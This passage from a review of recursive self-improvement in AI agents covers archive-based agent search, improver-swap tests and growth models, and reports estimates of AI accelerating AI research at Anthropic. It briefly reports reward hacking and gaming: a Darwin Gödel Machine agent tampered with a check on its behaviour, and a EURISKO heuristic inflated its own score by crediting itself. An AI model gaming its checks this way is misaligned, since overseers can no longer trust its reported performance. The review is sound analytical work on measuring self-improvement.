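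The DGM and HGM use the archive to choose parents, but they base each modification on a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the improver more of the archive. The improver may see a failed attempt alone or with a second attempt for comparison. The second attempt may be the same agent's work on another task, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake, or a different lineage's work on the same task. When comparing lineages, the improver tries to work out what the other agent did better and adapt it, rather than copying the other lineage's code.

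Both systems had 200 tests and created 24 versions with the same small open model. After the Polyglot run, Liu and colleagues also tried the evolved agents, without changing them further, on two other sets of software tasks.

| Tasks | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after Polyglot run | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
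| SWE-bench Multilingual, after Polyglot run | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Although the task sets differ, the starting agent's 68.3% is already well above the DGM's final 50%, so better language models have probably contributed more to these scores than archive search has. The comparison between HGM and Mendel is also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages, Mendel scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM's 77.9%, even though it still had one more kind of evidence than HGM. Luck could therefore account for a few points, and Mendel's lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks. Its 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to explain by luck, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

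*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) addresses the cost of testing. In SIFT, a language model acts as a judge, comparing each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents from the archive and choosing between them. SIFT ranks the agents from these choices and uses the ranking and test scores to select parents before all the tests have finished. On the full Polyglot benchmark, with the o3-mini model, SIFT raised the score from 14.2% to 35.1% for at most about $150. Three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the DGM's 30.7%. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8%. The judge in the best run was a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so some of the gain came from outside the system.

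SIFT's reported lead over HGM, 31.1% to 30.5%, is weak evidence that SIFT is better. HGM's score appears to come from a smaller set of tasks, because no number of solved tasks out of Polyglot's 225 gives 30.5%.

### The final choice of version

A bad version in an archive wastes some tests but does not destroy the good ones, so these systems do not need a guarantee that each accepted change is an improvement. There must still be good reason to believe that the version finally chosen is good, and having the highest score in the archive is not enough. The DGM's best agent scored 38.0% on the Polyglot subset used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the subset was not simply easier. As with the greedy rule, the highest score was probably partly due to luck.

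Fu and colleagues found a clearer case on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks. They selected agents after a search on 50 tasks, then ran each selected agent three times on all 89.

| Agent | Score during search | Average on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The highest-scoring agent was no better than the starting agent. Its main new feature, a check on its own work, was switched off by default, which the judge detected from the code. This is only one search, and a weaker judge did not rank the best agent first, so a judge's assessment cannot replace further testing.

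HGM makes its final choice by ranking versions on a conservatively low estimate of their true scores. Suppose one version has passed 9 of 10 tests and another 45 of 60. The first has the higher average. But if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the first version's true score has a 99% chance of exceeding about 53%, while the second's has a 99% chance of exceeding about 60%. HGM would therefore choose the second.

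A statistical test on fresh tasks could give a firmer guarantee, and the system would need to run it only once. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 235 paired tests give a 90% chance of confirming a true 30-point gain over the starting agent at a 5% error level. Confirming a two-point lead over the runner-up could again take tens of thousands of tests. So it is much easier to show that the search has produced an improvement than that it has found the best version in the archive.

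An archive protects only the stored versions. If an agent deletes outside data during a test, choosing a different agent later does not restore it, which is one reason these experiments run in isolated environments. The scores must also be accurate. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that tampered with a check on its behaviour. The developers discovered the tampering from the archive's record of changes.

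## Whether the improver improves: experiments

A self-improving agent's score can rise for a long time while its improver gets no better. Suppose the coding agent solves 40% of its tasks, and each change its improver makes fixes a tenth of the remaining failures. The score reaches 46% after one change, 65% after five and 79% after ten, though the improver is equally good throughout. Shrinking gains can also wrongly suggest that the improver is getting worse. Here, the first change adds 6 points and the tenth only 2.3 because fewer failures remain.

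### The improver-swap test

To find out whether an improver has improved, one has to change the improver and keep everything else the same:

1. Give the old improver a starting version of the agent, a set of tasks and a budget, such as five changes.
2. Measure how much the best version it produces gains on tasks it has not seen.
3. Restore the starting version and repeat both steps with the new improver.
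4. Run each improver several times, since luck affects both, and compare the gains.

In the example, the old improver takes the agent from 40% to 65% with five changes. If the new improver also reaches 65%, it is no better, even if it comes from a run that ended at 79%. If it reaches 72%, it is better, at least for these tasks and this budget.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison part of their definition of recursive self-improvement in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots. Both improvers must start from the same version with the same stored experience. Otherwise, the new one might win because it has notes about these particular tasks. Every updated improver must also beat the one before it, so a single successful replacement is not enough. They conclude that none of the robot research they surveyed meets this definition.

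The budget should cover compute as well as the number of changes, because an improver can do better just by running more trials before each change. In one ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent made every modification. This resembled a swap test, but the full system's higher score came from a run that cost about twice as much.

### EURISKO

In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO, a program that could alter its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Its predecessor, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with fixed heuristics and eventually stopped making interesting discoveries. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could examine or modify another. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something useful.

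EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. Lenat entered them in a national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. However, he had guided the program throughout and thought he deserved more of the credit than the program did. The wins also don't show how well a fleet would have done if the program had kept its original heuristics.

The worth values were not a reliable substitute for such a comparison. One heuristic earned a high value without improving anything, by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other heuristics' discoveries.

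Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained the limits of both programs in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs, and Lisp suits elementary mathematics, so a small change to a concept often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics were longer and less suited to Lisp, so a small change to one usually produced nonsense. EURISKO reduced the problem by dividing each heuristic into many small named parts, but someone had to design that representation. Language models have made this obstacle much less serious, because most of the program edits they propose at least make sense.

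### STOP and the strength of the model

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, applied a language model to the code of an improver. Its seed improver is a short program that receives another program and a way of scoring it. It asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then works as follows:

1. Score an improver by running it on a set of tasks and averaging the scores of the programs it returns.
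2. Call the current improver on its own code, with this average as the score to raise.
3. Use the program it returns as the improver in the next round.

The score in the first step is close to a swap test, since every improver starts from the same programs. Performance on held-out problems rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. It can fall because each round keeps the version with the best measured score, and that score may have been lucky.

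These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that the same seed improver can lead to better or worse improvers depending on the model it calls. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider STOP full recursive self-improvement because it never changed the model itself.

### An agent that can edit its improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, editing code is both the task and the means of improvement, so an agent that gets better at the task will probably get better at improving itself. An agent that gets better at another task, such as writing poetry, may not get better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed diagnosis step and chose tasks less related to editing code.

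A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. At first, the task agent calls a language model once and returns the reply, and the meta agent has one tool for running commands, another for editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining.

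The meta agent may change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to a model. It cannot change the language models, the task data, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, the method for choosing parents from the archive is also fixed and is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

A program can rewrite its own improver without circularity because the rewriting takes place between generations. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a design for agents that construct their successors, describes the general arrangement, in which the current rules stay fixed during one construction and the successor inherits the revised rules. Similarly, a hyperagent's meta agent edits a copy of the program, and the edited meta agent first acts when that copy becomes a parent.

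Zhang and colleagues used two main kinds of task. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it has to raise its torso as high as possible, which requires a different reward function. The table gives the median test results of five runs of 100 rounds each, with 95% confidence intervals.

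| Design | Paper review accuracy | Robot reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 71% (59–75%) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0% (0–13%) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0% (0–56%) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% (0–51%) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 59% (57–65%) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

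The full system did significantly better than the version in which the first meta agent made every change, so letting the meta agent change itself helped. But that version is a weak baseline. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger one because people rewrote its fixed step for these tasks, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant on either task.

The paper review scores also overstate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and a guess in that format would have been right about half the time. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and still reached 49% accuracy. So about 50 of the 71 points may reflect little more than correctly formatted answers.

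On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0%), about as much progress as the Darwin Gödel Machine made.

### Moving the improver to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct swap test on a task that the meta agents had never worked on. A task agent reads a solution to an olympiad-level mathematics problem and assigns one of four grades. The measure is improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*:

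imp@*k* = test score of the best agent produced in *k* rounds − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent stays frozen for all *k* rounds, so the measure covers how well it improves task agents but not how well it improves itself. Zhang and colleagues chose the best agent by its score on one set of problems and tested it on another, so a lucky result on the first set could not raise the reported score.

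They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards. In each run, they chose the agent whose descendants had gained the most over it on average, with less weight for more distant descendants. A child's gain of 10 points counted as 6 and a grandchild's as 3.6. Like the clade measure, this scores an agent by its descendants, but it counts their gains and favours gains that come in fewer generations.

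Each transferred hyperagent contained a task agent and a meta agent, and either could have caused a gain. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues undid the recorded code changes that affected one or the other, then ran each combination for 50 rounds.

| Transferred part | Gain in each of five runs, in points | Median gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 (0–13) |
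| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 (0–56) |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 (55–66) |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 (54–63) |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Its worst run gained 55 points, while the best run with the original meta agent and task agent gained 13. If the two meta agents were equally good, all five runs with the transferred one would beat all five with the original only once in 252 times. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which had worked on the same earlier tasks, gained nothing when Zhang and colleagues transferred them in the same way.

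This is the clearest evidence so far that a system has produced a better improver, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. The starting grader, like the starting paper reviewer, scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. A meta agent that had learned to fix this fault in paper review would have a large advantage in grading, even if it had learned little else. Repeating the test with a starting agent that gives answers in that format would show how much of the 62 points remains.

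The two meta agents also had the same number of rounds, but not necessarily the same amount of compute, because an evolved agent can make more model calls in each round, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues call a comparison at equal compute a natural next step.

The advantage shrank when both meta agents could keep changing themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 64% (55–72%) and runs that began with the original agent reached 61% (51–68%), a difference that was not significant. The main advantage of the transferred meta agents was speed, since they had already reached about 63% in 50 rounds without changing themselves, and another 150 rounds with self-modification added only about one point.

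Zhang and colleagues also started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by other researchers that had no format problem. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, accuracy on the 100 test problems rose from 67% to 70%. On the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader recognized more solutions that were partly or almost correct, though it was slightly worse at recognizing fully correct ones. The whole benchmark includes the problems used during the search, so some of that gain could be overfitting. Zhang and colleagues did not do a matching run with the original meta agent, so it is unclear whether the transferred one was needed.

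### What the meta agents had learned

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to general tools that the meta agents built for themselves. One tool recorded every version's score and checked whether recent versions scored higher than earlier ones. Another checked whether the paper reviewer gave nearly all papers the same verdict. After it detected a version that accepted 99% of papers, the next corrections raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

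The meta agents also kept notes for later rounds. In one run, the meta agent noted that version 55 was 63% accurate but too harsh, while version 64 was 61% accurate and better balanced. It then tried to combine the two approaches. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the meta agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection and proposed explicit reasons for rejection.

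These tools would plausibly help with any task, which fits the transfer result. But this explanation comes from reading the code, and the ablation removed the whole meta agent instead of one tool at a time. Some of the notes also record noise as if it were a finding. With 100 papers, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 5 points, so version 55's two-point lead over version 64 is very weak evidence that it is better.

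In a further experiment, the hyperagents could rewrite the way the system chooses parents. They soon replaced the initial random choice with known methods for balancing strong versions against little-tried ones. The average score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' methods and 0.532 with the fixed, human-designed formula. None of the differences was significant, so the agents may have improved on random choice but did not beat the human design.

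Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The swap test compares the first meta agent with only one later meta agent from each run. Evidence of acceleration would require successive meta agents to produce larger and larger gains from the same starting point.

### A swap test for every revision

Other systems edit an improver that consists of written instructions. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), Zefeng Wang and colleagues give an agent a library of skills, such as advice on finding objects in a house. A separate document, the meta-skill, contains instructions for diagnosing failures, looking up past experience, dividing the agent's budget, and proposing and revising skills. The system also revises the meta-skill, based partly on how well the skills descended from it perform.

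That signal has the weakness that the swap test is meant to avoid. If a search goes well, the meta-skill may be good, or the search may have started from a good skill library. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, therefore proposed a method called HMED, which runs a small swap test whenever the system considers a new meta-skill:

1. Go back to the search that prompted the revision and restore the skill library and history from its start.
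2. Run the search again twice, once with the old meta-skill and once with the new one.
3. Do the same from one other starting point, and average the differences in gain.
4. Adopt the new meta-skill if the average is above zero and the runs finished properly.
5. Keep a record of the comparison for later revisions, whether or not the system adopted the change.

Feng and colleagues found that the original search and the swap test often gave opposite results. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the results agreed in 18 cases and disagreed in 15. On ScienceWorld, which involves simulated experiments, they agreed in 6 and disagreed in 18. In another 27 cases, the swap test showed no clear difference.

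This supports the view that a successful search is poor evidence for a better improver. It does not prove that the swap test was right each time, because the test's runs were short and noisy. In one documented case, the new meta-skill raised the score from 0.80 to 0.84 at the first starting point and made no difference at the second. The average gain of 0.02 was enough for adoption. This is the same greedy rule applied to the improver, with no limit on the chance of accepting a useless revision.

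The ablation suggests that HMED's swap-test comparisons helped mostly by giving the improver better information for its next proposal, rather than by deciding which revisions to accept. With the Qwen3-32B model, the full method scored 54.11% on ALFWorld. It scored 49.25% when the system still used the swap test to accept revisions but did not show the records to the improver. SkillEvolver, which never revises its meta-skill, also scored 49.25%.

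Feng and colleagues also tested whether the learned meta-skills work from a new starting point. They froze each meta-skill, reset the skill library, ran one new round of skill discovery and tested the resulting skills on other tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 41.05% | 68.65% |
| SkillEvolver | 42.54% | 73.13% |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | 49.25% | 76.12% |
| HMED | 50.41% | 76.67% |

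Both methods that learn a meta-skill beat SkillEvolver by 3 to 8 points, which is further evidence that an improver can get better through revision. However, SkillEvolver is a separate system rather than an earlier version of either method, so running each method with its original meta-skill would give a cleaner comparison. HMED's leads over MetaSkill-Evolve, 1.16 and 0.55 points, are small enough to be due to chance.

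### More attempts instead of better instructions

An agent can also do better without any improver by using more compute on each task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling. The agent might search longer, check its work or make several attempts, typically without any lasting change. For example, if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success and the agent can recognize a correct answer, five attempts give it an 83% chance.

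Searching for a better agent takes many attempts at tasks. An improver that makes 50 changes and tests each on 100 tasks uses 5,000 attempts, enough to give the original agent five extra attempts on each of 1,000 tasks. A fair comparison between the original and improved agents would give the original those extra attempts. It would also limit how many attempts the improved agent makes per task, since some changes that improvers discover are just instructions to try several times and pick the best answer.

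*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026) compares automatically evolving a harness (the prompts, tools and other code around a language model) with simple test-time scaling. According to Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the comparison showed that evolving a harness may not beat test-time scaling, and that the evolved harness can badly overfit the tasks used in the search. If the two methods had equal budgets, this is a serious objection to many of the gains in this field, because most papers compare the final agent only with the starting agent or with other self-improving systems.

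The objection is weaker for an agent with a long working life. The 5,000 attempts are made only once, so over 100,000 later tasks they add one attempt for every 20 tasks, whereas test-time scaling needs extra attempts on every task. Test-time scaling also depends on recognizing the right answer among several, which is easy when there are tests to run but hard when predicting a conference's decision. Nor does it explain the mathematics grading result by itself, because that result compares two improvers. The risk there is that the better meta agent used more computing per round.

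Zhou tried to control for part of this by turning on the model's reasoning mode only while it rewrote the harness, so the evolved agent could not gain by reasoning longer in that mode during a task. Its progress score on text-based games still rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, 33.0 on Crafter, 25.0 on TextWorld and 15.0 on MiniHack. The model rewrites both the harness and the strategy for rewriting it. The gains are differences in score between the first and final harnesses, so they do not measure how much the revised strategy contributed.

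### A better improver or a better model

An improver consists of code or instructions and a language model that carries them out, and either can get better. Most of these experiments keep the model frozen and change only the code or instructions, which limits the possible gains. Zhou found no meaningful improvement on NetHack, which was too hard for the model with any harness.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, replacing Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-v4-Flash would have improved the agent more than HMED did. On ALFWorld, HMED raised Qwen's score from 45.15% to 54.11%, but DeepSeek scored 71.46% without any skills. DeepSeek without skills also beat Qwen with HMED on the other two benchmarks.

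Some systems also use a stronger model for the improver than for the tasks. In the hyperagent experiments, Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the code, while GPT-4o reviewed the papers and o4-mini graded the mathematics. Some of the progress may therefore have come from a stronger model writing instructions for a weaker one. The mismatch does not affect the comparison between the original and transferred meta agents, because both used Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

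If the model and the improver's code both change, the swap test needs four runs. Suppose that, from the same starting agent, the old code gains 10 points with the old model and 20 with the new one, while the new code gains 12 and 22. The new model then adds 10 points to the gain, and the new code adds 2. Unless the system also built the new model, most of the increase from 10 to 22 came from outside the system, though someone who compared only those two figures might credit the system's work on its own code.

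## Whether gains compound or run out

An improver can get better at every step while the system's progress slows. A swap test runs two improvers from the same starting point, but in a real run each improver starts where the last one stopped, after the easiest improvements are gone. Suppose each new improver would gain 25% more than the last from the same starting point, but the improvements left after each step yield only 40% as much. Each step then gains 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 times as much as the one before.

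### Adding up the steps

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the ratio of each step's gain to the one before it. If the first step gains 10 points on a scale with no upper limit, the total gain is:

| ρ | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 19.98 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

With ρ = 0.5, the total never exceeds 20. With ρ = 1, it grows steadily, and with ρ = 1.2, each gain is larger than the last.

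This model doesn't account for how long each step takes. If ρ is 1.2 but each step takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the gain per month falls by a fifth with each step. Steps may get longer because smaller gains take more testing to confirm. Confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many tests, so with ρ = 0.5, the fifth step would need about 256 times as many tests as the first.

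### Growth in continuous time

A common continuous model makes the speed of improvement depend on how capable the system already is:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*^*r*

Here *x* is capability, *t* is time, *k* is a constant and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, the system improves at the same speed however capable it becomes. The table shows three systems that start at *x* = 1 with *k* = 0.1 per year.

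| *r* | *x* after 5 years | *x* after 9 years | *x* after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | Infinite from year 10 |

All three start growing at 10% a year. With *r* below 1, growth never stops, but the growth rate falls, to 5% by year 20 in the first row. With *r* equal to 1, the rate stays at 10%, so growth is exponential. With *r* above 1, the rate keeps rising and *x* becomes infinite in a finite time. No physical system can do that, so the equation must become inaccurate before then.

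People use "acceleration" for two of these cases. In the run with ρ = 1.2, each step gains more points than the last, but if the steps take equal time, this is close to ordinary exponential growth. The percentage growth rate rises only when *r* is above 1.

The value of *r* combines several effects. Suppose that doubling a system's capability doubles the number of good ideas it has per month, but also makes each further improvement take about 1.4 times as many ideas. Then *r* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If progress depends equally on ideas and computing power for experiments, and the computing power is fixed, doubling the number of ideas multiplies the rate of progress by only about 1.4, and *r* falls to 0. It returns to 0.5 if computing power grows in proportion to capability. If more capable versions also take longer to check, *r* falls again.

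### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that *r* is high enough. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting system.

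Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The total gain would then be only about 21%.

He nevertheless found the thesis plausible, because small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. This example gives the thesis limited support, because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, and an equally gifted person today would find fewer easy discoveries left to make. It shows that ability can matter a great deal at one time, but the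 thesis requires the ratio to hold across generations.

Chalmers allowed the thesis to be about any capacity that helps a system create others with more of the same capacity, not just general intelligence. This makes the argument easier to defend, but a system could then become extremely good at designing its successors without improving much at anything else.

The thesis also leaves out time. Chalmers described a separate "speed explosion", in which computers that design processors work faster as the processors improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. This is the case *r* = 2. The calculation assumes that nothing else, such as building a factory for the new chips, slows the work down.

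In his later reply to his commentators, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### What history can say about the returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described how a system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. He called the resulting gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and proposed that each side of the debate write down the return curve it assumes, so that people could check which curves past observations rule out.

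The evidence he discussed includes human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, and each example can be read in more than one way. Our ancestors' brains kept growing even though larger brains use more energy, which suggests that the returns to a larger brain did not collapse. But the improvement came from natural selection, which did not speed up as brains grew, so this was not a feedback loop. Chips improved exponentially for decades although their designers' brains stayed the same. One could infer that faster-thinking designers would have progressed even faster, or point out that the industry needed more and more designers to keep up the pace.

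In chess, how quickly returns diminish depends on how one measures skill. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. Measured in points, returns diminish steeply, because each further 60 points requires another doubling. But 60 points also multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.4, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of computing power, and returns diminish far more gently. A claim about *r* therefore means little unless we know what *x* measures.

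David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that accelerating growth in general intelligence is unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find and partly because the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If coding takes half the time of a research project and becomes instantaneous, the project gets only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become such a constraint at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

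These objections are strong against the claim that self-improvement must lead to an explosion, but weaker against the claim that it could. If a system speeds up every part of research, only the physical steps remain slow, and nobody knows how fast ideas in AI will get harder to find.

### An estimate of the feedback in AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback. Their *x* is algorithmic efficiency, a more definite quantity than intelligence. It is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Researchers have cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

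In their model, *r* is the sum of two effects. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on how hard new ones are to make. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone gives a value well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. The other comes from better algorithms producing more capable AI models, which help find still better algorithms. If *r* exceeds 1, progress accelerates even when staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

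Their rough calculation has four steps:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
2. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add more than 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.
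4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, or about 9% more per point.

By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But they expect the benefit per point to rise as models improve, so they do not rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

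A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In the long run, feedback this strong would more than double the rate of progress that hiring and new chips would produce alone. Progress would settle at the higher rate instead of speeding up forever.

The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, it can at most halve the cost of the whole run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach.

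A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides some evidence for this. Participants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with about 16 hours of human work per 1% speed-up, as The Decoder reports from a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions. But this is one narrow task, and the models had a hard starting point because people had already found most of the easy gains.

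Computing power may be the most important limit. Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might find better algorithms that it could not use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and efficiency, *A*. With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, so this limit may rise too.

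### Measurements at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated that kind of task on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Work that Claude "leads" is at AL4, where people only supervise.

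The share had been under 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was at AL5. The ratings may be biased, since Anthropic used its own model to make them. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for the pace of progress, which it would meet if AI helped it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

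The same week, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports, was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times.

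This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading laboratory, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

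### Whether a doubling means that progress will keep accelerating

After the rate of progress doubles, it could level off or keep rising. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop at half the threshold strength would eventually double the rate and then leave it there. A loop above the threshold would also double the rate, but would then go on to triple it and more.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the second future a serious possibility. She starts from how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to double:

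- Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour must be worth the square of that, or about four to nine times as much.
- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

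Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But this agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

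Cotra's last step also gives a reason to doubt further acceleration. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled rate. That help seems to be growing, since staff reported about half as large a benefit from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On Cotra's assumption about labour and experiments, doubling the benefit raises research effort by about 41%. That increase would pass the 15% threshold only if the newer model were less than about two and a half points ahead on the capabilities index.

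A longer record would help settle whether gains compound or run out, but rising estimates do not show that the rate itself is rising. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate for Anthropic went from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within weeks. The last increase came from including unreleased models in the calculation, so it reflects better data at least as much as faster progress.

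### Laboratories with people in them

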